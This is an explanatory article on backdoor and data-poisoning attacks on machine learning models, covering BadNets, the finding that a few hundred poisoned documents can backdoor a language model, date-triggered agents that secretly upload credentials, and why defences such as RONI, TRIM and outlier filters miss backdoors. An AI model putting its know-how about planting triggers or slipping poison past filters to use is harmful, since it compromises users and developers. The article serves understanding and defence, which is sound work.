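# Backdoored models: why defences against accuracy-lowering poisoning miss them, and what a user who does not know the trigger can do

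## What is a backdoor, and what does the user of a model have to work with?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in a machine learning model that produces behaviour chosen by an attacker when a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. It leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a phrase, a date or a topic. The behaviour it activates, called the payload, may be a wrong label on a photograph, insecure code, or a command that sends a user's passwords to a stranger. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 and have since planted them in large language models and in agents, which are language models that run commands and operate other software on a person's behalf.

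The problem arises because most people who use a model did not train it. Training takes a lot of computing time, so firms hire others to do it, download finished models from public collections, or pay for access to a model on someone else's servers. They can test how well the model performs, but they cannot see which examples it learned from.

### How a model learns

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the pixels go in and a probability for each class comes out. The network does this in a series of layers. Layer *i* takes the numbers *a*ᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ), where φ is a simple non-linear function and *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are adjustable numbers called parameters, or loosely, weights. The intermediate results *a*ᵢ are called activations. Activations depend on the input as well as the weights, so a user who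 has the weights can compute activations only for the inputs they think to try.

Each training example for a classifier pairs an input with the correct answer, called its label. The training program repeatedly runs the examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error. Developers then check the network's accuracy on examples they held back from training. Nobody writes down the rules that the network applies. It can learn any regularity that reduces the error, including one that an attacker planted.

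Language models learn in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. At each point in a passage, the correct answer is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage is called pretraining and uses billions or trillions of tokens, many of them from the public web. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller set of examples for a narrower purpose, such as answering questions, refusing dangerous requests or typing commands into a terminal. The rounds of fine-tuning that turn a raw language model into a product are called post-training.

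### Three aims of data poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

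Some attackers want the model to perform badly overall. The taxonomy's term for this is availability poisoning, and a plainer one is accuracy-lowering poisoning. In an early example from 2008, attackers wrote "spam" messages containing long runs of words that also appear in legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on these messages began to reject legitimate mail.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on only a few inputs that the attacker selected before training, such as one malicious file that the attacker wants a virus scanner to let through. A backdoor gives the attacker more freedom because it works on any input that contains the trigger, including inputs that did not exist when the model was trained.

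There are few documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and an incident at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from the public after release, and Vassilev and colleagues mention no trigger in any of these cases. Researchers have learned about backdoors largely by planting them on purpose.

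### A worked example: BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started from a standard network that recognises handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images and brightened one pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner of each copy, where ordinary images are always dark. They gave the copies false labels. In one version of the attack, they labelled each copied 0 as a 1, each copied 1 as a 2, and so on. They added the copies to the training set and retrained the network without changing its architecture, which already had enough capacity to learn both the ordinary task and the hidden rule.

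An attacker wants a backdoored model to have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the payload appears.

Gu and colleagues repeated the attack on a detector of American road signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and they trained the detector to read a stop sign with the sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

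| Task and trigger | Clean accuracy, honest network | Clean accuracy, backdoored network | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each shifted up by one | 99.50% | 99.52% | 99.44% |
| Road signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Road signs, picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Road signs, picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The digit network did slightly better on ordinary images with the backdoor than without it. On road signs, the backdoor did some damage that doesn't show in the averages. The network with the bomb trigger recognised 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, while the clean network recognised 88.3%. A buyer with no clean network for comparison would have trouble noticing the drop. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the backdoored network labelled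 a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The backdoor also survived fine-tuning. The researchers took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. Its accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly above the 72.7% of a network fine-tuned from a clean one. With the sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network.

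### The same attack on a language model

In the digit attack, the smallest share of stamped images that Gu and colleagues report as successful is 10%. An outsider could not poison 10% of a language model's training text, because there is too much of it. Earlier work on pretraining assumed a rate of 0.1%, but for a large model even that would mean planting an enormous volume of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of training data that is poisoned matters. Their backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, each poisoned document opens with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, continues with the trigger (the word SUDO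 in angle brackets), and ends with 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total. They scored the attack by how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly broken down.

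One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a twentyfold fall in the poisoning rate made little difference. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

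Later experiments complicate the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent 161 times with different mixtures of poisoned and clean conversations. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up nearly half of the data, which supports the rule. But the clean examples also affected whether a backdoor stayed inactive without its trigger. When they were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when they were outnumbered.

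In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. After they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests mentioned other names or none, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Their explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, training does little to tie the new behaviour to it, and the clean examples supply the contrast. Diluting a poisoned dataset is therefore no remedy, and in some cases it makes the backdoor work.

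Gibberish is a mild payload, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), using a payload that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained models on it, and put the models through clean post-training to make command-line agents. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command on 92.7% of triggered prompts. At that size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

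That attack used far more than 250 documents, though. With a rare string of characters as the trigger and only 2,500 documents, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. No experiment has yet combined one study's small number of documents with the other's dangerous and durable payload.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate rose with size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. After instruction tuning, a common form of fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the poison's effect and their largest kept under 15%. However, their poison shifted a general preference for one named entity over another, and fine-tuning may remove a preference more easily than a rule tied to a trigger.

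### Three ways in

Poisoned data is the route open to outsiders. The attacker publishes web pages or contributes examples, and an honest developer trains on them unawares.

A malicious trainer, such as a contractor or a publisher who uploads a model for anyone to download, has much more control and can choose all the data and alter the training procedure. Pallakonda and colleagues took this role and trained agents that did ordinary work correctly until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agents added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. They issued it on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it, and in the main test their replies never mentioned it. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as attacks that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, but an attacker who uses a date as the trigger does not need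 to control the inputs, because the date arrives anyway.

The attacker can also edit the weights of a finished model directly, with no training at all.

How a backdoor was inserted affects whether any poisoned examples are left to find. If an outsider poisoned the developer's training set, the examples remain there. A malicious trainer can delete them, and an attacker who edits the weights creates none.

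### What the user holds

Two kinds of defender appear in this literature. The data holder trains the model and can inspect the training set. The user receives the finished model without its training data and does not know of any trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the most restricted version of the user's position, in which the user has the model's weights but no training data and no trusted model to compare with, and does not know whether anyone has tampered with the model. The paper points out that many earlier defences assumed more access or knowledge than this.

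Some users also have a clean set or a reference model. A clean set is a small collection of examples that the user trusts. A reference model is a trusted copy of the model from before the suspected tampering, usually the base model it was fine-tuned from. The table lists four levels of access. At every level, the user has neither the trigger nor the poisoned examples.

| What the user has | Typical case | What it allows |
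|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A model on a company's servers | Sending inputs, reading outputs, and checking an agent's commands before they run |
| The weights | A model from a public collection | All of the above, plus computing activations for any input and altering the model |
| The weights and a clean set | The same download, plus some trusted examples | Measuring clean accuracy, recording normal activations, and retraining |
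| The weights and a reference model | A fine-tuned version of a base model that the user trusts | Comparing the two models' weights and their answers to the same inputs |

A reference model helps only if it predates the tampering. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the base model already contains the backdoor, and a comparison with it may show nothing unusual.

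A user with the weights can search for an input that activates the backdoor, which researchers call trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases, and the trigger need not be a fixed phrase. The test models that Hughes and colleagues built respond to triggers as varied as the token "pls", a statement of the year, a prompt written in Gen-Z slang, and any discussion of a certain famous person. However, the user usually knows which behaviour would be worst, such as compliance with harmful requests, and can test for that.

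A user who searches widely enough will also find things that look like backdoors in clean models. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean models, or clean inputs, that it wrongly flags, and a high detection rate means little unless this rate is also known. Researchers also publish their defences, and an attacker who knows which one the user will run (an adaptive attacker) can design the backdoor to withstand it.

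## How do defences against accuracy-lowering poisoning work?

An attacker who wants a model to do badly on ordinary inputs usually controls only a small share of the training data, so the poisoned examples must have an effect out of proportion to their number. The classic defences look for that effect so that the data holder can remove suspicious examples before training.

### Testing what each example does to accuracy

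*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) presents both the spam-filter attack described earlier and a defence against it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. They call the method a "dictionary attack" because a single message can contain a whole dictionary.

Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures the harm each message does. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the full procedure:

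1. Start with a pool of about 1,000 labelled messages that the data holder treats as clean. Set 50 aside for calibration. From the rest, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 training messages *T*ᵢ and 100 quiz messages *Q*ᵢ.
2. For each candidate message *z*, train one filter on *T*ᵢ and a second on *T*ᵢ plus *z*.
3. Run both filters on *Q*ᵢ and average the change in the number of correct answers over the three pairs: Δ(*z*) = ⅓ Σᵢ [correct(*T*ᵢ + *z*, *Q*ᵢ) − correct(*T*ᵢ, *Q*ᵢ)]. Do this separately for legitimate mail and for spam.
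4. Compute the same change for every calibration message. Reject *z* if either of its changes is more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Each quiz set contains 50 legitimate messages, and the table shows how many the filter recognises. The calibration messages have a median change of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the cut-off is −2.4.

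| Candidate added to the training set | Quiz set 1 | Quiz set 2 | Quiz set 3 | Average change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 47 | 49 | | |
| Ordinary advertisement | 48 | 46 | 49 | −0.33 | Keep |
| Spam containing a whole dictionary | 39 | 41 | 37 | −9 | Reject |
| Spam containing the words of one expected business offer | 48 | 47 | 48 | −0.33 | Keep |

In the first real test, with validation sets of 50 messages, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by an average of at least 6.8. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack message without a false alarm.

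The larger test by Barreno and colleagues gave similar results. When 1% of the training messages were dictionary spam built from words common in online newsgroups, the filter recognised only 47% of legitimate mail, down from 97%. RONI rejected all the attack messages and brought the figure back to 95%. It also rejected about 3% of harmless messages and made training roughly a hundred times slower, because it trains several extra filters for every candidate message.

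The last row of the table shows a weakness that both papers report. In a "focused attack", the attacker wants to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing the words likely to appear in it. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only 25% of the attack messages. The filter then recognised the target as legitimate in 21% of cases, compared with none without RONI. RONI can detect only harm that affects the filter's score on its quiz messages. Few of those messages resemble the target, so the attack barely changes the score.

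### Dropping the examples that the model fits worst

RONI also tests examples one at a time, so it can miss poisoned examples that each do little harm alone. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) found this problem in linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price, from a weighted sum of the inputs. Under their strongest attack, one type of model had an error 18% higher with RONI than with no defence.

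Their alternative, TRIM, uses the model's own errors. Suppose the training set has *n* clean examples and the attacker has added α*n* poisoned ones, with α below 1. TRIM looks for the *n* examples, and the model parameters θ, that together give the lowest loss:

min over θ and *I* of *L*(*D*ᴵ, θ), where *I* contains exactly *n* examples.

Here *D*ᴵ is the chosen subset of the training data and *L* is the mean squared error, plus a penalty on large weights in some versions. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so TRIM alternates between two easier problems:

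1. Choose *n* examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the model's error on every example, including those left out, and keep the *n* with the smallest errors.
3. Fit the model again to the examples just kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

Neither step can increase the loss, and the number of subsets is finite, so the procedure must stop. In the experiments, it took at most a few dozen rounds.

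Suppose five houses have sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each house's price equals its size, so the correct slope is 1. An attacker adds a house of size 5 with a price of 0. A line through the origin fitted to all six houses has a slope of 0.69. TRIM starts by fitting a line to five houses chosen at random. If it leaves out the smallest house, the slope is 0.68. The false house then has an error of 3.4, and the next largest error is 1.6. TRIM drops the false house, fits the line again and gets a slope of 1.

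Jagielski and colleagues also prove a bound. Let θ* be the model trained on the clean data alone and θ̂ the best possible solution to TRIM's problem. Then there is a set *D*′ of at least (1 − α)*n* clean examples for which

MSE(*D*′, θ̂) ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) · *L*(*D*clean, θ*).

The clean data is one of the subsets TRIM could choose, so the chosen subset's average loss cannot be higher than the clean data's under θ*. At most α*n* of the chosen examples are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)*n* are clean. Even if these clean examples account for all of the loss, their average loss is at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean data's average loss under θ*. If α is 20%, this factor is 1.25. But the guarantee applies to the best solution overall, and the alternating procedure may stop at a worse one.

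In practice TRIM did better than the bound. The researchers tested it on data about house prices, loans and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with poisoning rates of up to 20%. Without a defence, their attacks raised the mean squared error to as much as 156 times its original value, and in one warfarin model they changed the predicted dose by 139% or more for half of the patients. With TRIM, the error was at most 1% higher than an unpoisoned model's.

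TRIM has to be told how many examples to discard, though, and in practice the data holder doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested the effect of a wrong guess. Guessing too low left some poison in, guessing too high made TRIM discard useful data, and both mistakes raised the error on new inputs.

### Removing outliers, with a bound on the damage

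A data holder can also remove examples that lie far from the rest of their class before fitting any model. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies two such filters for classifiers with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the centroids (average inputs) of the two classes. The sphere filter keeps an example (*x*, *y*) if its distance from its own centroid, ‖*x* − μ_y‖, is at most a radius *r*. The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the centroids, and keeps the example if |⟨*x* − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋_y⟩| is at most *s*. The examples that pass both filters form the feasible set *F*.

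Surviving a handful of known attacks proves little about the next one, so Steinhardt and colleagues looked for a limit on the damage that any attack could do. They worked with linear classifiers, which predict the sign of θ·*x*, and with the hinge loss, ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) = max(0, 1 − *y* θ·*x*). This loss is zero when the model is right by a comfortable margin and at least 1 when it is wrong. If the attacker adds ε*n* poisoned examples to *n* clean ones and the data holder trains a model θ̂ on whatever passes the filters, then approximately

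E[ℓ(θ̂; *x*, *y*)] ≤ min over θ of { (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + ε · max over (*x*, *y*) in *F* of ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) }.

The left side is the test loss, which is the finished model's hinge loss averaged over new inputs from the same source as the clean training data. On the right, the sum runs over the clean training examples, and the last term is the amount of poison multiplied by the loss on the worst example that the filters would let through.

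The derivation has four steps:

1. With enough data and a suitable penalty on large weights, the average loss on new inputs is close to the average loss on the clean training examples.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the surviving poisoned examples can only increase the total.
3. If the filters remove few important clean examples, the data holder is in effect choosing the θ that minimises this total. The worst case is therefore the attacker's maximum, over all sets of poison that fit inside *F*, of the data holder's minimum.
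4. Letting the attacker choose after seeing θ can only make things worse for the data holder. The attacker's best move is then to put all the poison at the single worst point in *F*, which gives the right side of the formula.

Any θ gives a valid bound, so the algorithm searches for a θ that makes the bound small. It repeatedly finds the point in *F* with the highest loss under the current θ and adjusts θ to reduce that loss. The points it finds also form an attack, which shows how close the bound is to what an attacker can achieve.

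The bound was tight enough to be useful on two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 7% on the digits and 10% on the animals. No attack the researchers tried pushed the error above 4%. When the classifier judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. These inputs have almost 90,000 dimensions, one for each distinct word, and many of the words are irrelevant to the task. An attacker can therefore move poisoned inputs a long way inside the feasible set without crossing either limit.

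Those figures assume that the data holder knows the true centroids. A real data holder has to estimate them from data that includes the poison. With up to 5% poison, this made little difference on the image tasks. At 30%, the attacker could shift the centroids, rotate the slab and place examples well outside the original limits, and the error on the digits rose to 40%. Computing the bound also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to assess a filter at the design stage. The bound doesn't hold for neural networks, because their loss is not convex and an attacker might steer training into a poor solution that the analysis does not consider.

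### Attacks that pass the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, then built attacks designed only to lower accuracy. They tested these attacks against five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class.

| Filter | Examples it removes | How the attacks got past it |
|---|---|---|
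| L2 (the sphere filter) | Those far from the centre of their class | Choosing the most harmful points within the limit |
| Slab | Those far from the centre along the line between the classes | Choosing the most harmful points within the limit |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Steering training towards a model that fits the poison |
| SVD | Those outside the main directions in which the data varies | Concentrating the poison, so that it becomes one of those directions |
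| k-NN | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Placing poisoned examples close together |

Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poisoned points need not weaken an attack. For common two-class linear models and a fixed convex feasible set, copies of two points, one in each class, can produce any model that a more varied set of poisoned points could.

The loss filter, which resembles the first round of TRIM, took more work to get past. The attacker first trains a "decoy" model on the clean data plus test examples with false labels. The decoy does badly on the test set but fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poisoned examples that the decoy fits well and that pull training towards it. The data holder ends up with a model close to the decoy, so the poison has a low loss under that model. On a spam dataset drawn from the emails of the energy company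 Enron, the loss filter limited the error from one attack to 10%, but a version with a decoy raised it to about 24% against all five filters.

The error without poison was 3%, and the attacker added poison equal to only 3% of the clean data. On the IMDB reviews, the same amount of poison raised the error from 12% to 29%. The earlier certificate could not guarantee safety on either dataset.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and the models were linear. When the data holder used a different loss function, or went through the data only once, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other filters still failed.

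### What newer defences add

Work from 2025 and 2026 responds to these more careful attacks. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) proposes four filters against Beta Poisoning, which places false examples close together near the centre of the class it targets, where an ordinary outlier filter would not remove them. Two of the four filters rely on this closeness, and they achieved perfect detection on standard image datasets. However, all four depend on patterns specific to this one attack, and an attacker who knew about them could spread the poison out.

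For regression, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) shows that TRIM and two similar methods fail when the attacker keeps each false example close to the real data and adds more of them. Past a certain point, the clean examples can have larger errors than the poisoned ones, so a method that discards the examples with the largest errors removes clean data. The paper's defence, BayesClean, fits a model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and rejects examples outside a confidence interval around them. It does not need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

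Certificates are no longer limited to linear models. One established approach splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, which limits how many of the models a single poisoned example can affect. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead bounds the effect that poisoning can have on a training run. Its certificates are sound, meaning that a vulnerable model is never certified as safe, but the method may fail to certify a safe model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes this limitation for standard, unmodified training by writing the problem in a form that an optimisation program can solve exactly. Its certificates are both sound and complete, meaning that the method can also certify every safe model.

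### The assumption behind all three methods

RONI, TRIM and the outlier filters assume that poisoned examples either harm average performance or stand out from the clean data. This is reasonable when the attacker wants errors everywhere. Jagielski and colleagues accept that TRIM may keep some poisoned examples, because they reason that those close to the legitimate data do little damage. The attacks by Koh and colleagues hide individual examples well, but they leave a spam filter with an error of 24%, which a data holder would notice when testing it on trusted mail. The assumption is less reliable for the focused attack on a single email, because the filter still works for almost all other mail. It is less reliable still for a backdoor, which can leave accuracy unchanged on inputs without the trigger.

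## Why do those defences miss a backdoor?

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) give two reasons in *Neural Cleanse*, an early paper on finding backdoors in image classifiers. Most defences against poisoning search the training set for examples that change a model's performance a lot. This search works less well against a backdoor, they write, because the poisoned examples do not affect performance on clean inputs. It is also impractical for the user, who does not have the training set.

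These defences miss a backdoor for two separate reasons. They are designed to catch poison that lowers accuracy, and a backdoor need not lower it, so even a data holder who can inspect every example may miss the poison. The user also has no access to the training data, and so could not run even a perfect filter for poisoned examples.

| | Accuracy-lowering poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Data holder | Can filter the training set and can see the damage in tests | Can filter the training set, but the poison does little damage for a filter to find |
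| User | Cannot filter the training set, but can see the damage in tests and reject the model | Cannot filter the training set, and the tests look normal |

A user of one of the spam filters that Koh and colleagues poisoned would notice its errors and could switch to another, but a user of a backdoored filter would see no reason to switch. Users often can't retrain the model from scratch, because they don't have the original data.

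We can take it as given that the user lacks the training set, but whether a backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged is an empirical question, and the evidence on it is less clear.

### Errors that a test set cannot show

Let *p* be the share of inputs in ordinary use that happen to contain the trigger. A model's overall error rate is then

error = (1 − *p*) × (error on inputs without the trigger) + *p* × (error on inputs with the trigger).

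An attacker who wants to lower accuracy raises the error on inputs without the trigger, which are nearly all inputs. A backdoor raises the error only on inputs with the trigger, and the attacker picks a trigger that very few inputs contain, so *p* is tiny.

If a classifier gets 5% of all inputs wrong and a backdoor raises its error on triggered inputs to 95%, the overall error rises by *p* × 90 percentage points, where *p* is the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger. The table shows the change that a tester with 10,000 ordinary examples would have to notice.

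| How often the trigger occurs naturally | Rise in overall error | Triggered examples expected among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 points | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9 points | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.009 points | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00009 points | 0.01 |

If one input in a million contains the trigger, 99 out of 100 such test sets contain no triggered example. If a set does contain one, the tester sees one extra mistake among about 500.

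Some triggers are common, such as the word "pls", which Hughes and colleagues planted. A test on real users' messages would include it, but the tester would also have to measure tone, which a count of correct answers does not record. *p* can also change over time. Pallakonda and colleagues trained an agent to upload credentials from 2026 onwards, so *p* was zero until the end of 2025 and one afterwards. A test run before 2026 with the correct date would not have revealed the backdoor.

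A data holder can also hide the backdoor by accident, by drawing the validation set from the same poisoned collection as the training set. Some validation examples then carry both the trigger and the attacker's false label. The backdoored model gives that label, so its answer counts as correct.

### Three defences on one poisoned dataset

Suppose a data holder has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. An attacker has stamped a 3×3-pixel patch on 500 of them and labelled all 500 "aeroplane".

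RONI trains models with and without a suspect example and compares their accuracy. If the data holder removes one stamped image, 499 remain, so the backdoor survives and accuracy on ordinary photographs has no reason to move. Removing all 500 at once would get rid of the backdoor, but accuracy would probably still change by less than it does between two training runs on the same data. (Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so no two runs end in quite the same place.)

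In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) measured how little a backdoor can affect a network's accuracy. They trained a network to recognise 1,283 people. They then added five slightly altered copies of one person's photograph, labelled as somebody else, to the training data, and repeated this attack ten times. Without poison, the network identified 97.83% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The ten poisoned networks scored between 97.50% and 97.85%, a spread of 35 images in 10,000, and all ten backdoors worked every time.

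Wang and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues when they write that searching for examples that alter performance has proved less effective against backdoors. Chen and colleagues never tried such a search, so their results only imply that it would fail.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) comes closer to a direct test, although it studies targeted poisoning rather than backdoors. Its attack builds poisoned examples that do little harm to overall performance. On a detector of malicious Android apps, the researchers ran RONI against 97 successful attacks, and it stopped none. A variant that measured each example's effect on the attacker's target stopped only 15%, because no single poisoned example had much effect even on the target. The researchers did not run RONI on an image task because it would have meant training more than 50,000 networks. A data holder with our 50,000 photographs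 would have to train a similar number.

TRIM fits a model, drops the examples with the highest loss and fits it again. This works on house prices because no single line can fit both the true prices and the false ones, but a neural network can fit both the clean photographs and the patched ones. TRIM would begin with 49,500 photographs chosen at random, and about 495 of them would carry the patch. The network would learn from these to answer "aeroplane" whenever it sees the patch, including on the five or so patched photographs that TRIM left out.

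A classifier's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. If the network gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.99 on a stamped image, the loss is 0.01. On a clean photograph of a half-hidden cat, it may give "cat" only 0.4, and the loss is 0.92. TRIM therefore throws out 500 difficult but genuine photographs and keeps the poisoned images. Its guarantee still holds, because it covers only the loss on clean examples, which is low.

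Measurements of real training runs support this explanation, although the losses on poisoned and clean examples can differ early in training. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, tracked the two losses separately. In most cases the loss on the poisoned examples fell faster, since a link between a trigger and one class is simpler to learn than what the ten classes look like. With the small BadNets patch it fell more slowly than the clean loss, perhaps because the random alterations made to each image during training disturbed so small a pattern, but the network had learned the patch well by the end. TRIM does not use these early differences, because it compares the losses after the model has fitted both kinds of example.

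The certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues limits the average loss on new inputs from the same source as the clean training data. This covers only the part of the error formula above for inputs without the trigger. A model can therefore satisfy the certificate while getting 5% of ordinary inputs and 95% of triggered inputs wrong.

The outlier filters behind the certificate do no better on this dataset. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours contains 3,072 numbers, and the patch changes only 27 of them, or less than 1%, so the image's distance from the centre of its class hardly changes. The false label matters more, because it puts a stamped cat among the aeroplanes, but raw pixel values separate cats from aeroplanes poorly.

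### The defences that Chen and colleagues tried

When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no published defence against this kind of attack, so they tried three obvious ones.

One possible defence is to count labels. All the poisoned images carry the attacker's chosen label, so that label might appear suspiciously often. But the clean data already had far more photographs of some people than of others, and an attack that needs five images barely changes the count.

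Next they ran an outlier filter, which averaged all the training images and removed the 5% furthest from the average. They tested it on two of their strongest attacks, and it removed none of the poisoned images. The filter was crude because it used one average for all 1,283 people and measured distance in raw pixels, so its failure doesn't show that every outlier filter would fail.

Finally, they gave the defender a large supply of trustworthy data. They took a face-recognition network whose first 37 layers someone else had trained on clean photographs, and used the poisoned data to train only the last layer. If a backdoor has to live in the early layers, this should block it. The results depended on the trigger:

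| Trigger | Whole network trained on poisoned data | Only the last layer trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| One person's photograph | 5 images, 100% success | 5 images, 100% success |
| Faint cartoon over the whole image | 230 images, 95.7% success | 1,154 images, 92.7% success |
| Faint random noise over the whole image | 115 images, 97.4% success | 11 images, 99.9% success |

The clean layers made the cartoon backdoor harder to plant and the noise backdoor easier. None of these attacks on the partly clean network lowered its accuracy on clean inputs. A data holder who builds on a trusted base model therefore can't assume that its clean early layers will prevent a backdoor.

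### How one model can hold two rules

All of this depends on whether the model can learn the attacker's rule without getting worse at its ordinary task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out when this is possible.

A small example shows the main idea. Each input is a pair of numbers (*x*₁, *x*₂). In ordinary data, *x*₁ lies between −2 and 2, *x*₂ is always 0, and the correct answer is the sign of *x*₁. The model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and answers with the sign of the result. The weight *w*₂ has no effect on ordinary inputs because *x*₂ is always 0, so clean data does not constrain its value.

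The attacker takes some inputs with a negative *x*₁, sets *x*₂ to 1, and labels them positive. Training can now settle on *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 3:

| Input | Score | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | Positive | Positive |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | Negative | Negative |
| (−2, 1) | −2 + 3 = 1 | Positive | Negative |

The model gets every ordinary input right and every triggered negative input wrong. In the digit attack of Gu and colleagues, the always-dark corner of the image played the role of *x*₂, and the network could use those pixels for the attacker's rule without becoming less accurate on the digits.

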